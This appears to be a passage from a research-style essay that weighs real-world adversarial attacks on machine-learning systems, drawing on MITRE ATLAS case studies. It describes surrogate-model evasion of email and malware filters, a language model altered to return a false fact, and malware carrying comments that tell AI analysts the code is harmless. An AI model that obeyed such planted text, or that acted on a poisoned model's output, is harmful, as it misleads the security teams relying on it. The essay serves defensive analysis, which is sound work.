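Such models clearly could reach victims. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes a 2023 exercise in which the firm Mithril Security altered a language model so that it returned a false fact, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. It also includes a 2025 incident in which the security company ReversingLabs found models there that opened a connection to an attacker's machine when loaded. The second case was ordinary malware inside model files, so it shows that criminals already use public model libraries to spread malware, but not that they use dormant triggers.

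### What has happened outside laboratories

MITRE labels each ATLAS case study as an exercise or an incident. The table lists the four exercises most similar to the staged attack alongside three incidents that each share a part of it.

| Target | MITRE's label | Who attacked | Genuine data | Attacker's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint's email filter, 2019 | Exercise | Silent Break Security, a security firm | Emails with the filter's scores | Yes |
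| Palo Alto Networks' detector of malware traffic, 2020 | Exercise | The company's own researchers | About 60 million web-traffic headers | Yes |
| An internal Microsoft Azure service, 2020 | Exercise | Microsoft's own test team | The target's training data | No, the team took the target itself |
| A Kaspersky malware detector, 2021 | Exercise | Kaspersky's own researchers | Malware and clean files | Yes |
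| A Shanghai tax office's face check, from 2018 | Incident | Two people | Face photographs from a black market | No |
| A commercial detector of phishing pages, 2022 | Incident | Unknown | None known | None known |
| Anthropic's Claude, 2026 | Incident | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, by Anthropic's account | Claude's answers to 16 million queries | Yes, to copy its abilities |

The Palo Alto Networks exercise follows the five stages most closely. The researchers gathered about 33 million harmless and 27 million malicious headers and trained a stand-in model that caught about 99 per cent of the malicious ones, with a false positive rate of about 0.01 per cent. They then edited malicious headers, sent them to the detector and adjusted them until it rated them harmless with more than 80 per cent confidence. MITRE's summary describes a model with data and performance similar to those of the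 production model, so the result may not carry over fully to the detector customers had.

The researchers who attacked Proofpoint's email filter used its own scores as training labels. The filter left these scores in the headers of emails it had checked, so the researchers sent many emails through it, collected the scores and trained a small network to predict the most informative one from the words in a message. This copy showed them which words raised or lowered the score, and emails written with that knowledge did better with the real filter. The attack applied Papernot and colleagues' method to a live commercial product, but without their technique for choosing queries. Proofpoint could have seen the account names and the volume of test mail if it had looked for them.

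MITRE records this as a successful bypass, but Raff, Benaroch and Farris rate the risk as low in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025). Citing Proofpoint's own response, they point out that the researchers had not attacked several other parts of the detection system.

Accounts of the target also differ in the Kaspersky case. MITRE's record describes it as one of Kaspersky's anti-malware models. According to Kaspersky's own account, the team built a simple network similar to the one in the product and trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malware. They set its threshold so that it would wrongly flag one clean file in 100,000, and at that setting it caught about 60 per cent of malware. An attack with full access to the model, which only added material to files, hid about 89 per cent of the malware that the network had caught. On those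 figures, its detection rate would fall from 60 to about 7 per cent.

The staged version assumed that the attacker could not see the network. Anti-malware software often computes a file's features on the customer's machine and sends only those to the company, so an attacker can learn what the features are and get verdicts by scanning files. Kaspersky's team trained surrogates of different designs on files the original network had not seen. Attacks developed on the surrogates worked about as well on the original as the direct attack had, and sometimes better, though they took more steps. The company says its products combine several kinds of detection and pass unclear cases to human analysts, so fooling one network would not be enough to get malware through. This is a vendor's statement about its own product, but it fits the Gmail test, where the researchers had to deal with an extension check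 and an older rule-based tool as well as the model.

At Azure, the team logged in with a valid account, found and copied out the model file and its training data, prepared its examples offline and tested them through an exposed interface. The attack did not involve pretraining. An intruder with this much access could also steal many other things from the company.

In two incidents recorded by MITRE, attackers misled a deployed model for money without needing the model's gradients. The two people who defrauded the Shanghai tax system bought photographs of faces, turned them into videos with ready-made software and fed these to the face check through modified phones. They collected $77 million. In the other incident, a man passed an American identity check by wearing the same wig in his selfie as in the photograph on a forged licence, and received at least $3.4 million in unemployment payments.

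The campaigns against Claude are the only incident here in which the attackers trained their own model on a large scale. They sent 16 million queries through about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Their aim was to reproduce Claude's abilities, and MITRE does not describe anyone using the copies to craft adversarial examples. Still, the case shows that some attackers will go to this much trouble to query a target, which answers one possible objection to the staged attack.

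### Whether real attackers need such methods

Raff and colleagues argue that most applications have no immediate need for a model hardened against adversarial examples. Their reasoning is a comparison of costs. Hardening lowers accuracy on everyday inputs, so the owner pays a little on every input to avoid a loss on the few that are attacks. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that hardening costs, and $r$ the number of times worse a successful attack is than an ordinary mistake. Their equation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the hardened one misjudges attacks no more often than anything else. Leaving aside the cost of training, it can be rearranged to give the share of inputs that must be attacks before hardening pays:

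$$p^{*} = \frac{z}{r(A-z)+z}.$$

In the paper's example, $r = 1$, the original model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks. The hardened model must then be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth using. For the CIFAR-10 classifier that lost 10.5 points to adversarial training, more than 11 per cent of inputs would have to be attacks.

In the Gmail case, by contrast, an attacker could download the model without breaking in anywhere, a malicious file reached an inbox, and Google thought the problem serious enough to change the service.

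The formula shows that the two positions are closer than they look. The adversarial training that Google's researchers tried cut accuracy from 99 to 97 per cent. If a successful attack did no more harm than an ordinary mistake, the training would be worthwhile only if at least about one file in 50 were an attack. If an attack did a hundred times as much harm, about one in 5,000 would be enough. The researchers rejected that defence and chose the secret key, which barely reduced accuracy. With $z$ near zero, $p^{*}$ is near zero too, so even very rare attacks justify the change. Google's decision is therefore good evidence that a defence with little loss of accuracy was available, but weak evidence that such attacks are common.

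Raff and colleagues also make exceptions for governments, for banks and other targets where success would be lucrative, and for companies whose models go into other people's products. A mail service with billions of users is surely an attractive target. The Gmail case does count against their treatment of full access. They call evasion with full access impractical in most settings, because an attacker who has it has probably already broken in. Published models and models inside apps are exceptions. In another ATLAS exercise, from 2025, the firm Skyld recovered several models from Google's Photos app for Android, some stored without encryption.

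Detected attacks support the view that simpler methods suffice. The 2022 phishing pages carried hand-altered brand logos, which got past the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, though other parts of the system flagged the pages. MITRE's record of the case is based on a study by Apruzzese and colleagues. According to Eykholt and colleagues' summary, that study found only small traces of adversarial inputs, which used blurring, cropping and misspelling, and no sign of any published attack. MITRE's record and the study describe the same detector, so they count as one piece of evidence.

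Malware authors have recently begun to target language models, which many security teams now use to read suspicious files. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), published by Cisco's threat-research group Talos on 8 October, covers 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. All contained plain-language text meant for an AI analyst. The earliest was a short script that gave an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top, addressed to language models, described the code as a harmless prime number generator. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four actors.

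This is nearly the opposite of the staged attack, because it needs no data, surrogate or queries, only a sentence copied from someone else. In Fetterman's tests, even the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in only about 35 per cent of runs. Because the text has to be readable, a defender can always search for it. An earlier sample in ATLAS, from June 2025, had no effect on the models that the security company Check Point tested. So attackers do now consider the AI systems that might stop them, but they try the easiest methods first. A criminal who can get the same result by copying a comment or repacking a program has little reason to train 512 surrogates.

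Staged attacks may be more common than their absence from the incident records suggests. The phishing pages were discovered because another component caught them. An attack that succeeded with a single ordinary-looking input would leave nothing to report, and neither would a fraud that no customer disputed. Catalogues such as ATLAS are therefore bound to contain more failed or conspicuous attacks than successful ones that went unnoticed.

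A company can partly overcome this by having people carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions, which Raff and colleagues recommend whatever the threat. If a check of 3,000 random inputs finds no attacks, the true share of attacks is below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For a service with a million inputs a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 attacks daily. Ruling out a rate of one in 5,000, at which adversarial training might have been worthwhile for Gmail, would take about 15,000 checks.
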